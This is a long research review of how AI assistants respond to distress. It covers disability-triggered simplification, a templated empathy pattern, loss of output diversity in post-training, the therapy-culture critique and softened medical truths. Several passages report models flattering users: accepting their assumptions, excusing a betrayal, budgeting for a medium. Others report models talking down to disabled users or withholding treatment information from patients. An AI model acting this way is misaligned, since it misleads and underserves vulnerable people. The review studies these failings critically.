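The rates are mostly low, and the study didn't ask users how they felt about the replies. Some attributions may have been right, and a user might have welcomed them. The researchers added the identities artificially, and an AI judge did the scoring, though one of the authors checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 98%. The study tested no base models, so the cause could lie in pretraining, post-training or both. A more detailed system prompt, written with a clinician, cut the attributions to below 1% overall and raised the rate of providing crisis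 resources to between 93% and 100%. But it also made the models less likely to mention the identity, which could be a loss for someone whose identity does matter to their distress.

### Simpler answers after a disability is disclosed

The models in *CompAlssionate Other* changed people's reasons. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied whether models also lower their estimate of what people can understand. They asked five open-weight models 500 technical questions from ten subjects. Each model answered every question once with no personal information and again after each of 26 disclosures of disability, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility", which produced 65,000 pairs of answers.

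To measure lost depth, the team combined four scores, each between 0 and 1:

EARS = 0.45 F + 0.30 C + 0.15 J + 0.10 R

F is the loss of mathematical notation, C of rigorous content, J of technical terms and R of words that mark reasoning, such as "therefore". The average was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.39), with physics highest at 0.53 and medicine lowest at 0.21. In one pair, a model derived the Black-Scholes equation for pricing options in full. After a question about a screen reader, it replaced the derivation with an analogy to insurance and offered more detail, although screen readers can handle properly formatted equations.

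These averages probably overstate the effect. None of the four scores can fall below zero, and a model's answers vary between attempts, so two answers to the same question would usually produce a positive score even if the disability made no difference. A fairer baseline would compare pairs of answers given without any disclosure. Two other results are more persuasive. Reading difficulty, which could have moved either way, fell by 0.86 of a school grade. Across 300 comparisons, 100 raters with relevant backgrounds preferred the answer without a disclosure 82.4% of the time when asked about access to knowledge. Upadhyay and colleagues did not examine how the models were trained, and say they can't attribute the effect to any stage of training.

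They call the burden on users an "inclusion tax". A disabled person can ask again for the full answer, accept the simpler one, or stop mentioning the disability. The last option means trimming what they say to suit the audience, much like the user who deleted two sentences about their bad nights. The omission can also make the answer worse. A blind student who doesn't mention using a screen reader may get every equation, but in a format the software can't read aloud.

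## The common pattern in models' empathic replies

When a message about suffering triggers neither a refusal nor a crisis referral, an assistant usually replies with sympathy. These replies tend to use the same elements in nearly the same order, without mentioning having been through the same thing. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified this empathy template in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) by comparing 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 replies from people, all to Reddit posts seeking support.

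### Ten tactics

The researchers first listed the ways a writer can show empathy in a sentence. They started with the psychological literature, revised the list as they read real replies, and ended up with ten "tactics" that a coder can identify in the text.

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction, as in "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation | V | Affirms or normalises the person's feelings |
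| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the person's situation or feelings |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's strength or worth |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do |
| Information | I | States facts or names resources |
| Questioning | none | Asks to learn more |
| Assistance | none | Offers to help personally |
| Self-disclosure | none | Shares an experience of their own |

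The last three have no letter here because they are not part of the template.

In the first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 posts about relationships, work, travel and mental health. The researchers told them to write as a close friend would. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered the same posts and were told to act as a "peer supporter" and write 100 to 150 words. Human coders marked the tactics phrase by phrase.

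The second study used 1,000 new posts and newer versions of the three models. For the human replies, the team took the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the tactics. In a trial on the first study's replies, it had agreed well with the human coders on self-disclosure (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect) but less well on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45).

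### Turning a reply into letters

Replacing each marked phrase with its letter, and merging repeats that stand next to each other, turns a reply into a short string. The researchers then described common strings with a regular expression, a notation programmers use to search for patterns in text. The template opens like this:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The symbol ^ marks the start of the reply. X? allows one emotional expression or none. [PV]+ requires at least one letter from the set P and V, in any order and number. [XE]? allows one emotional expression or statement of empowerment, and [AIP]+ requires some advice, information or paraphrasing. The full template continues by alternating two sets, reassurance and then more advice:

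`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

A reply matches if it passes through every set, or if it ends earlier with nothing left over, provided it has completed the opening.

Here is the validating reply to the nerve-pain question, with its last sentence reworded as a suggestion:

| Phrase | Letter |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | X |
| "you're going through this." | P |
| "Six years is a long time, and it makes sense that" | V |
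| "you feel worn down." | P |
| "With the right support, many people find relief." | I |
| "It might help to talk to a pain specialist." | A |

The reply's string is XPVPIA. X fills the first slot, PVP the second and IA the fourth, so the template matches the reply and covers all of it. With the original ending, "Have you considered talking to a pain specialist?", the reply would not match, because that ending counts as a question followed by advice, and the question would interrupt the sequence. The peer account that begins "Nine years for me" doesn't match because it opens with self-disclosure.

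The template is also fairly loose. A reply coded PVP matches it, even though such a reply only restates and affirms and gives no advice. A high match rate therefore doesn't mean that the replies are nearly identical.

### How many replies fit

| Writer | Average words | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
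| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Psychology-trained writers | 234 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| **Second study** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 179 | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 168 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 120 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 183 | 6.4% | 90.3% |

The researchers developed the template on the first study's replies, so the second study is the fairer test. In the second study, the template still matched 60–83% of each model's replies but almost none of the Reddit comments. GPT-4 Turbo far exceeded its word limit, yet 83% of its replies matched, which is some evidence against the possibility that the limit pushed models towards a compact formula.

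In one case, GPT-4 Turbo replied to a person whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply opened with an expression of sympathy, described the passion for the game as understandable and praised the person for recognising the problem. It then listed six suggestions, including time limits, deep breathing and seeing a therapist. It contained no questions about what the person had done to themselves or whether they were safe.

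The low match for Reddit comments shows that people write differently from models, but it doesn't prove that people differ more from one another, since Reddit comments might follow a template of their own that nobody looked for. Two other studies measured variety directly. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo's replies to 24,114 posts with 138,758 replies from members of 55 Reddit communities. The researchers converted each reply to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model's replies lay 57% closer to their common centre than people's replies did to theirs.

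*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2026) compares how 968 Americans and four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, comforted an AI that played someone in trouble. It measures a message's novelty as one minus its similarity to the most similar message from another supporter in the same scenario. Average novelty was 0.18–0.20 for the models, 0.44 for a random sample of human conversations, and 0.35–0.38 for the tenth of human conversations that scored highest for empathy. Skilled comforters therefore wrote messages that were somewhat more alike than other people's, but still about twice as novel as the models'.

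The human conversations in that comparison came from many people, whereas each model supplied 100 conversations by itself. One person who comforted 100 strangers would repeat themselves too. But few people comfort that many strangers, while a popular assistant answers millions of people.

### The missing peer voice

None of the 303 model replies in the first study contained self-disclosure, while 17.2% of those by psychology-trained writers did. In the second study, 68.2% of the Reddit comments contained it. The gap between the two human groups is unsurprising, since the paid writers answered whatever posts they received, while people on Reddit often reply because they have lived through something similar. The second study also selected long, popular comments, which may have favoured personal stories.

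Other comparisons found the same pattern without that selection. In Saha and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo's replies used "I", "me" and similar words 70% less than community members' replies did, and referred to the past 62% less. The researchers read 50 of the posts closely and found that some asked specifically for people who had been through the same thing. Community members answered with their own stories, while the model gave well-organised guidance, such as advice to see a professional or join a support group. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that even therapists wrote in the first person more than models did.

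Self-disclosure also explains part of the low match rate on Reddit, because a comment that opens with the writer's own story can't fit the template. But it explains only part, since even if every matching comment came from the 31.8% without self-disclosure, only a fifth of those comments would match.

None of the ten tactics specifically covers passing on what other sufferers have reported, which an assistant could do without claiming the experience as its own. Under the coding rules, "many people with long-standing nerve pain write that mornings are worst" would probably count as information, along with phone numbers and facts about breathing exercises. In the second study, 58% of GPT-4o's replies, 48% of Qwen3's and 20% of Llama 3.3's contained any information. Most of Llama's replies therefore probably included nothing from other people's accounts, apart from brief remarks that others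 feel the same way, which count as validation.

Some standards for good empathy discourage personal stories. Kumar and colleagues counted "self-oriented responding", which shifts attention from the other person to the speaker, as a fault, and their AI coach taught people to do less of it. That is sound advice for someone who interrupts a friend's bad news with their own. But if developers applied the same standard crudely to training data, they could also penalize replies like "nine years for me", which may be exactly what a person with nerve pain came to the forum to read.

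### Why raters like the replies

People tend to prefer the models' replies when they don't know who wrote them. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, 500 people rated replies for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. The three models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20, while those by psychology-trained writers averaged 3.71. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen model reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 61% of the time.

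Reviews of other studies show the same pattern. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 results collected in *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) favoured AI. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found that AI did better in 13 of 15 studies based on real patients' questions or complaints; the two exceptions concerned dermatology. Pooling 13 of the 15 studies gave AI an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points on a ten-point scale.

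Length may account for some of this, since busy doctors write short messages and *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies are rated more compassionate. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's advantage over plastic surgery staff was no longer statistically significant when its replies were brief. But length cannot explain the result for the psychology-trained writers, whose replies were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and longer than those of the other two models.

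The choice of raters is a more serious limit. Most of the studies Howcroft and colleagues reviewed relied on clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, and 14 of the 15 used unvalidated measures of empathy. Gueorguieva and colleagues also used raters who hadn't written the posts. These raters preferred the template to replies by paid writers, most of whom also disclosed nothing about themselves. They rated no Reddit comments, so the study doesn't show that people prefer the template to a reply from someone who has been through the same thing.

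It also doesn't show that the template caused the higher scores. About 40% of the psychology-trained writers' replies also fit the template. Comparing the ratings of those replies with the rest would be a more direct test. Under Kumar and colleagues' standards, unsolicited advice is a fault, and the template usually contains a good deal of advice, which is some reason to doubt that it raised the scores.

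*AI-Generated Empathy* notes that people rate a text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it, and that they still tend to prefer empathy from a person.

### How good replies become uniform

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, explains the models' high ratings as a "wisdom of the crowd" effect. When many people guess an animal's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, and the average is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton (2026) argues that a model does something similar with the many consoling messages people have written. He told the Association for Psychological Science in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that averaging "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses".

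The same process would make replies alike, because an average varies less than the things averaged. But people in distress do not all need the same reply, whereas an animal has one true weight. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of reader and three personal replies, each suited to one kind. Readers rate the reply that suits them 5 and the other two 3, so each personal reply averages 3.67. If everyone rates a general reply 4, it has the best average, and a model trained on average ratings will learn to give it to everyone. Every reader then gets a reply they rate 4, although they would have rated one of the personal replies 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reply can win most comparisons while serving each person less well than a reply suited to them.

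Averaging also works badly for testimony because it cancels out personal details as if they were errors, leaving advice to pace yourself and be kind to yourself.

Users may not notice the uniformity at first, because models paraphrase so much that each reply seems written for its reader. In Saha and colleagues' study, the model's replies stayed closer in meaning to the post than people's did. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several conversations. It may also persist when the conversation changes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared eight models with human supporters as users revealed more about themselves and then returned to lighter subjects. All eight validated more than the people did overall, and their validation changed differently from the human supporters' as the conversation became lighter. In one example, the human supporter alternated between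 validating and factual replies, while GPT-4.1 became more validating about a similar everyday topic after the user had confided in it.

### Whether post-training causes it

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested no base models, so it is unclear from their results which stage of training produced the template. They suggest that the uniformity probably comes from how machine learning models compress information and reproduce patterns in their data. They also take the similarity between model families as a sign that differences in training mattered little. Qwen's match rate fell from 90% to 60% between versions, which doesn't fit that view well, though the posts and the coding method also changed.

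Compression doesn't explain why models settled on this pattern rather than another. The first study's models seem to have adopted the manner of a trained helper, one of many voices in the pretraining corpus, even though the prompt asked for a peer. They used the ten tactics in nearly the same order of frequency as the psychology-trained writers, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, while the two human groups correlated with each other at only 0.37. A model that simply reproduced popular Reddit comments would usually produce a personal story.

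Post-training could plausibly have selected that voice. Yang and colleagues compared open models and found much more validation after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Studies of other tasks find that outputs become much less varied during post-training, but disagree about when most of the loss occurs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed three lines of Olmo 3 models, all trained from the same base model, across 15 tasks such as summarising, coding and story writing. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in their outputs changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

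| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model's largest loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, where its examples came from only two other models. The ordinary assistant learned from a broader mix of examples and lost more variety during preference training. The choice of examples may therefore matter as much as the training method. On many tasks, the range of words held steady or grew while the range of meanings shrank, so a model can vary its wording and still repeat the same point.

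*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a loss of variety at every stage of OLMo 2's training. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a Mistral base model gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers in ten attempts at a question. The average fell to 8.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.0 after preference training, a much smaller loss than Olmo 3's.

The best evidence that pretraining is partly responsible comes from *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026). Fortier and colleagues asked base models to complete a metaphor about time and got varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request. With that change, 87% of the answers from Llama 3.1's base model compared time to a river, and 85% of those from Olmo 3's compared it to a thief. The preference for a stock image was therefore present before any post-training, and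 writing in an assistant's voice was enough to bring it out.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach Llama new metaphors during fine-tuning. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, while repeating it five to seven times did. If empathic replies work the same way, adding a few unusual ones to the training data would not replace the common pattern. But the experiments only covered metaphors on five subjects, and base models may have picked up an assistant's habits from chatbot text in their pretraining data.

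On this evidence, pretraining probably supplies the template's stock phrases, and post-training makes models use them by default. The lack of self-disclosure is easier to attribute to post-training, because a base model continuing a forum thread would likely write as another member and might share personal experiences. Gueorguieva and colleagues consider this lack understandable as a design choice, since users might find a model's personal stories deceptive.

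Researchers could test both ideas by looking for the ten tactics in replies from each released stage of an open model. The base model would answer the same Reddit posts twice, once as the next comment in the thread and once after an assistant's greeting. If the template appeared only after the greeting, the model had already learned it in pretraining, and writing as an assistant triggered it. If the template appeared only in the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning examples would be the more likely source. The replies would also show at which stage the model stops telling personal stories, and whether it stops describing what other sufferers have reported at the same stage.

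## The critique of therapy culture, applied to validating assistants

An assistant that follows the empathy template talks rather like a counsellor. It tells people that their feelings make sense and suggests where they can get help. Since the 1960s, several sociologists have argued that this way of talking has spread from the consulting room into ordinary life and does harm there, a result critics call therapy culture. If they are right, an assistant with hundreds of millions of users spreads it further, even if each reply is kind.

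### Three critics and where they differ

In *The Triumph of the Therapeutic* (1966), the American sociologist Philip Rieff argued that older cultures healed people by committing them to a community and its purposes, which were usually religious. People learned what they were suffering for, and feeling better was a by-product. After Freud, in Rieff's account, feeling better became the purpose. Rieff wrote that religious man was "born to be saved", while psychological man is "born to be pleased". He admired Freud and saw no easy way back to faith.

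Frank Furedi, a sociologist in Britain, worried more about self-reliance than about faith. *Therapy Culture* (2004) argues that schools, employers, governments and the media have come to treat people as emotionally fragile. In Furedi's view, people who learn to see a redundancy or a failed exam as a threat to their mental health turn to professionals instead of trusting their own judgement or one another. Part of Furedi's evidence is a steep rise in the use of words such as "self-esteem", "trauma" and "stress" in British newspapers.

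In *Saving the Modern Soul* (2008), Eva Illouz argued that therapeutic language had spread so widely because people found it useful. Managers used it to handle conflict at work, and couples used it to negotiate marriages that feminism had changed. Fluency in it became a social advantage that middle-class people were more likely to have. Illouz still criticised the life story it encourages, in which an old wound explains a person's troubles and recovery means returning to that wound again and again. But she did not judge the present against a lost age of faith or community, as Rieff's followers tend to do.

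Rieff, Furedi and Illouz would probably each object to a different part of the validating reply to the nerve-pain question. The reply offers relief as the only goal, which was Rieff's concern. It tells the user they feel worn down, although the user mentioned only six years of pain, and assumes they need support, as Furedi would expect. Illouz might ask which users are at ease with this kind of talk and which find it foreign.

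### From therapy culture to chatbots

Essayists have since applied the critique to chatbots, and they disagree about who is to blame. Compact's *how therapy culture led to therapy bots* argues that the therapeutic professions worry about chatbots but overlook their own part in creating the demand. It cites a count by *The Times* of nearly 16.7 million TikTok posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist.

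The blog post *AI therapy* (2024) quotes a column in *The Times* by James Marriott, whose view is closer to Rieff's. He sees a lonely person confessing unhappiness to a chatbot as a symbol of "21st-century solipsism", the product of a myth that people find fulfilment within themselves. He accepts that therapy has benefits but thinks happiness ultimately comes from friends and loved ones.

Damage's *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy* (2025) objects from within psychoanalysis. It argues that children become separate people through frustration as well as loving care, and that therapy that revives the fantasy of merging with someone else can push a vulnerable patient deeper into delusion. If so, a chatbot that only mirrors its user is bad therapy, and critics of therapy culture and defenders of therapy could both oppose it.

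The argument that these writers share has three premises:

1. Therapy culture treats ordinary adversity as an emotional injury that needs expert care.
2. Tuned assistants speak this way by default.
3. This crowds out religious, political, stoic, comic and communal ways of understanding suffering.

The conclusion is that users lose resources that the pretraining corpus contains.

The first premise is about society, so tests of chatbots cannot settle it. *Concept Creep* (2016), by the psychologist Nick Haslam, gives it some support by describing how psychologists widened terms such as "trauma" and "abuse" to cover milder cases. The case against assistants could still hold if the premise were false, because an assistant could treat ordinary grief as an illness even in a society that did not.

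### What models recommend for ordinary grief

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the second premise. The team wrote short descriptions of 19 people, 17 with a mental health condition and two with troubles that probably needed no treatment. Each description had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a family carer or the person concerned. The team followed each version with one of five questions, either an open one about what the model would recommend or one about medication, therapy, procedures such as brain stimulation, or apps. They put every combination to 41 models three times, with no system prompt, and collected 35,055 replies.

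In one of the two control cases, a person whose spouse died three weeks ago cries a lot, sleeps badly and has little appetite, but still manages from day to day.

In reply to the open question, the models named an average of 5.0 interventions for the bereaved person, compared with 11.8 across all 19 cases. The average for the other control, someone mildly stressed by a new job, was 1.6. These counts include support organisations, helplines and books as well as treatments.

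Supportive psychotherapy, in which a therapist mainly listens and helps the person cope, appeared in 54% of replies. Under the study's definitions, this figure counts neutral mentions as recommendations and combines answers to the open question with answers to the direct question about therapy, so the models may have suggested it unprompted much less often. The difference was large for the meditation app Calm, which models recommended to the bereaved in 84% of replies to the question about apps and 1.1% of replies to the open question.

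The researchers also asked 29 of the models to rate every option from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (among the first to consider). For the bereaved person, supportive psychotherapy averaged +2.8 and "no psychotherapy" averaged +1.8, just below the rating for a good choice. The models therefore considered it reasonable to leave ordinary grief untreated, but they preferred therapy. For the stressed worker, they ranked the option of no intervention first or joint first in 93% of ratings.

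Models often recommended consulting a professional, which is the clearest support for the critics. When asked the open question, they did so in 79% of answers about the bereaved person, 53% of those about the stressed worker, and 87% across all cases. The true figures may be lower, because in a sample that people also checked, the AI coder found such advice in 85% of replies and the human coders in 74%. The coding also does not separate "see a therapist" from "see a doctor if this gets worse".

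Models' replies were more cautious about complicated grief therapy, a treatment for grief that stays severe long after a loss. Models rated it −0.03 for this case. The researchers searched for replies that mentioned the therapy, then searched those for statements that it was unnecessary for now or would be appropriate only if the grief persisted.

| Who asks | Replies that mention the therapy, out of 246 | Mentions with such wording |
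|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 103 | 92% |
| Carer | 71 | 85% |
| Bereaved person | 72 | 78% |

The bereaved person was less likely than a clinician to hear of this therapy, but more likely to hear of it without being reassured that they probably didn't need it. This difference is based on few replies, and the keyword search missed at least one that called the therapy unnecessary. Individual replies varied a good deal. In one reply to a bereaved person, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote that "grief isn't a problem to solve" but still recommended grief counselling. Qwen Flash strongly recommended counselling, and complicated grief therapy in particular.

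On this evidence the second premise is half right. Models do distinguish grief from illness, but they still tend to direct a grieving person to an expert. The test may also make the models look better than they are, because the carer and the bereaved person both say the grief seems normal. Someone who feared they were ill might get a different answer. But a person who asks what you would recommend has asked for a recommendation, and a friend would probably offer one too.

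### What clinicians hear and patients do not

Across all 19 cases, 66% of replies to clinicians recommended consulting a professional, compared with 95% of replies to carers and to patients. Much of that gap is expected because clinicians are professionals themselves, but the models also gave patients less information than clinicians.

Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. In reply to the open question, models recommended it to 92% of clinicians, 36% of carers and 18% of patients. When the question was about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. So the models had the information and would share it with patients, but usually only when asked about medication. The 20 models that never volunteered it to patients rated it +2.2 when a patient was asking and +2.0 when a clinician was asking.

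Flathers and colleagues point out that clinicians' versions always named the condition, while most of the others described symptoms, which may explain part of the difference. Caution about naming a stimulant to someone who may have misdiagnosed themselves is also defensible, because the models rated the same drug below zero for bulimia and anorexia. Still, Furedi complains that therapy culture moves judgement from people to professionals, and models do something similar when they discuss treatments with a clinician but refer the patient elsewhere.

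### How models' advice compares with people's

The audit counted treatments but did not measure tone. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Social Sycophancy* with the ELEPHANT test, whose findings on raters' preferences came up earlier. They gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, on subjects such as romance, exhaustion and loneliness. GPT-4o then marked each answer for four behaviours.

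| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the asker's feelings | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the asker's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

The advice described in the third row is closest to what the critics fear, because it leaves the person's situation unchanged and addresses their feelings about it. In one example, a person describes a partner who lies and apparently steals their medication. The human adviser tells them to end the relationship, while GPT-4o suggests communicating openly and encouraging the partner to get professional help.

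However, Cheng and colleagues found no sign that raters favor replies that offer only ways of coping. In preference-training data, the preferred replies were no more likely than the rejected ones to do this. If post-training teaches models to offer coping instead of change, it may do so through the example replies in supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that most of the increase in validation occurs at that stage.

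The human figures may not be a good standard for how people comfort one another, since people who answer strangers online can be curt. A friend would probably acknowledge someone's feelings much more than 22% of the time. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Neither this study nor the audit included base models, so neither can show that post-training caused the pattern.

### Whether other ways of understanding suffering disappear

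Evidence on the third premise is thin, and most of it concerns religion. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions such as "How can I get over my depression?" and "How to practice forgiveness?" An AI judge found that only about 8% of answers made any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, people on average thought that an answer to such questions would "maybe" refer to religion.

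The study's design exaggerates the gap, because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions where the models' answers fell furthest short of what people expected. One of their examples of an omission is an answer to "How old is the universe?" that gives only the scientific estimate. Another answer, to a person who regrets their mistakes, received no credit although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also contradicts itself on grief, listing it among the subjects where models mention religion most and later among those where they mention it least.

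An answer can also mention religion but replace its meaning. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a pattern it calls "Emotional Validation without Formation", in which a model is warm but gives little moral guidance. One model recommended forgiveness as a way for the user to heal. Christians traditionally regard forgiveness as a duty, whether or not it makes them feel better. Rieff described the same reversal, in which feeling better, once a by-product, becomes the aim.

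In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tested what advice models give when they know the user's faith. They wrote 555 dilemmas based on the texts of seven religious traditions and of Western philosophy, and gave them to five models. In each conversation, the user described a dilemma, then pushed back once. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (a wise member would endorse it).

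When users did not mention a faith, advice on the Catholic and Sunni Muslim dilemmas scored −0.03 on average. Adding one line that identified the user as a practising believer raised the average to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71. For Buddhism, Taoism and Western philosophy, the average was +0.45 without any information about the user. This is some evidence that philosophical ways of facing hardship, including Stoicism, fare better by default than religious law.

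The researchers also read a sample of the failures and inferred habits they call "default therapeutic priors". Models treated guilt as a symptom to relieve, vows as open to revision, and religious duties as personal options. In one conversation, a user had betrayed a friend and wanted to feel forgiven without asking the friend for forgiveness. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted at first, but when the user insisted, it replied that moving on without a confession "isn't avoidance, it's just landing the plane".

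An exchange about grief went worse. Fourteen months after her mother's death, a woman wanted to fit weekly sessions with a medium into her budget and to silence her sister, who called it a scam. Qwen told her that she was not wrong to seek solace in a way that felt meaningful to her, and added $600 a month for the medium to her budget. The Catholic Church forbids consulting mediums, but a secular friend might have objected just as strongly.

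Kadous and colleagues drew their list of habits only from failures and did not have independent readers check it. They attribute the habits partly to training models to be helpful, but they tested no base models. Both this team and Wingate's include members of faith organisations, which have an interest in how AI treats religion. A low score for advice to a user who never mentioned a faith may not be a fault. An assistant that told every unhappy spouse that marriage vows bind for life would serve Catholics better and many other people worse. Whether leaving such advice out is suppression or filtering therefore depends on the user.

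Assistants can mostly still draw on religious ideas but leave them unspoken, and users can often get them by saying they are religious. In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), an assistant designed around the African ethic of Ubuntu quoted Philippians to a user who had chosen to read the Bible, and led another in prayer on request. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit users who take existential and spiritual questions to general-purpose chatbots. The users most likely to miss out are those who would welcome a religious answer but don't think to mention their faith.

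Evidence on the other traditions is weaker still. Kumar and colleagues compiled a list of ideas found in poorly attuned replies to personal troubles, and telling someone to be strong comes first. If developers turned such findings into rules, models might learn to avoid stoic advice. But the same list includes leaning on friends and family, so it may only show that people dislike stock phrases. No one seems to have measured political or comic responses directly. Someone who has waited two years for a pain clinic appointment might be helped by an angry post about waiting lists, or by a joke about the relative who recommends yoga. Researchers could count how often base models, tuned assistants and forum members offer each kind of response to the same posts.

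### Replies in defence of validation

The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation a central part of dialectical behaviour therapy, which she developed for people who were often suicidal. Clients felt misunderstood when therapists only pressed them to change, but acceptance alone left their lives as they were, so the treatment combines the two. Linehan wanted therapists to validate only what is valid. A therapist can tell someone that fear makes sense after an assault without agreeing that they should never go out again. By that standard, the models' high rate of validation in ELEPHANT matters less than their tendency to accept the asker's assumptions.

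*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) criticises ELEPHANT on similar grounds, because it can count deserved warmth as sycophancy. The paper's own test follows a conversation over ten turns and scores agreement separately from acknowledgement of feelings. If a user is frustrated with a colleague, a model fails if it calls the user "traumatized", a rule Furedi would agree with, but it also fails if it ignores the frustration. The eight models tested tended either to give in to the user or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold. A developer who responded to the critics by training models not to validate users could expect the same coldness.

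Assistants can also fail by treating suffering as too ordinary. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, faults them for treating a normal emotional response as a clinical problem, such as by recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on little evidence. It also faults a counsellor who remarks that most people go through difficult periods and then moves straight on to solving the problem. Some critics of therapy culture would prefer something close to the second reply, but the experts who judged it thought it played down the client's distress.

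Many people may get too little validation rather than too much. Some of the adults Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to an AI because they feared being judged, and the young people in Bortolotti's emergency recordings were doubted when they described their distress. Neither study shows how common this is. In UnHerd's *chatbot therapy will make you a monster* (2026), a therapist who opposes chatbot therapy still writes that the older "stiff upper lip" culture "caused terrible harm".

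Finally, scholars dispute the critics' account of therapy culture. Rieff offered a theory of culture with little data. Furedi's newspaper counts show that certain words became common, but not that readers became more fragile, and a growing archive will contain more of almost any word. The sociologist Katie Wright argued in *Theorizing Therapeutic Culture* (2008) that stories of decline overlook how therapeutic language helped people speak publicly about violence and sexual abuse that families and churches had kept private. Communal and religious ways of understanding suffering had sometimes been the reason nobody listened to them.

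## Hard truths about terminal illness, grief and chronic pain

An assistant can acknowledge someone's fear well and still leave them badly misinformed about how long they are likely to live. Softening a painful fact means changing what one says about it so that it hurts less to hear. A speaker can leave the fact out, hedge it until it seems doubtful, or move on to something more hopeful.

Suppose someone whose lung cancer has spread to other organs asks, "Will chemotherapy cure me?" A candid reply might be, "It's very unlikely to cure cancer that has spread this far, but it can give people more time and ease some symptoms." The softened replies below, also invented, contain no false statements, but each could mislead.

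| Form of softening | Reply | What the person may come to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out | "You will probably have it every three weeks. Common side effects are tiredness and nausea." | Cure is the aim |
| Hedging | "Everyone responds differently, and your oncologist knows your case best." | Cure is an open question |
| Turning to hope | "Treatments keep improving, and many people do better than they expected." | Cure is likely |

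Hedging is accurate when the facts are uncertain. Nobody can tell a person with terminal cancer exactly how long they will live, and a reply should say so. But there is little doubt that chemotherapy won't cure them, and an assistant that uses the same cautious wording for both questions hides the difference in certainty.

Leaving the answer out is suppression if the person wants it, and may be filtering if they would rather not know yet.

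### How doctors handle a poor prognosis

People softened bad news long before assistants did, so what assistants say should be compared with what doctors actually say. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long they expected 468 patients to live after referral to a hospice in Chicago. The patients lived for a median of 24 days. About 20% of the predictions were accurate to within about a third, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, the doctors predicted 5.3 times as long as the patient lived, though patients who died within days inflate that average. For the 38 patients who lived more than six months, the predictions averaged about 70% of the actual time.

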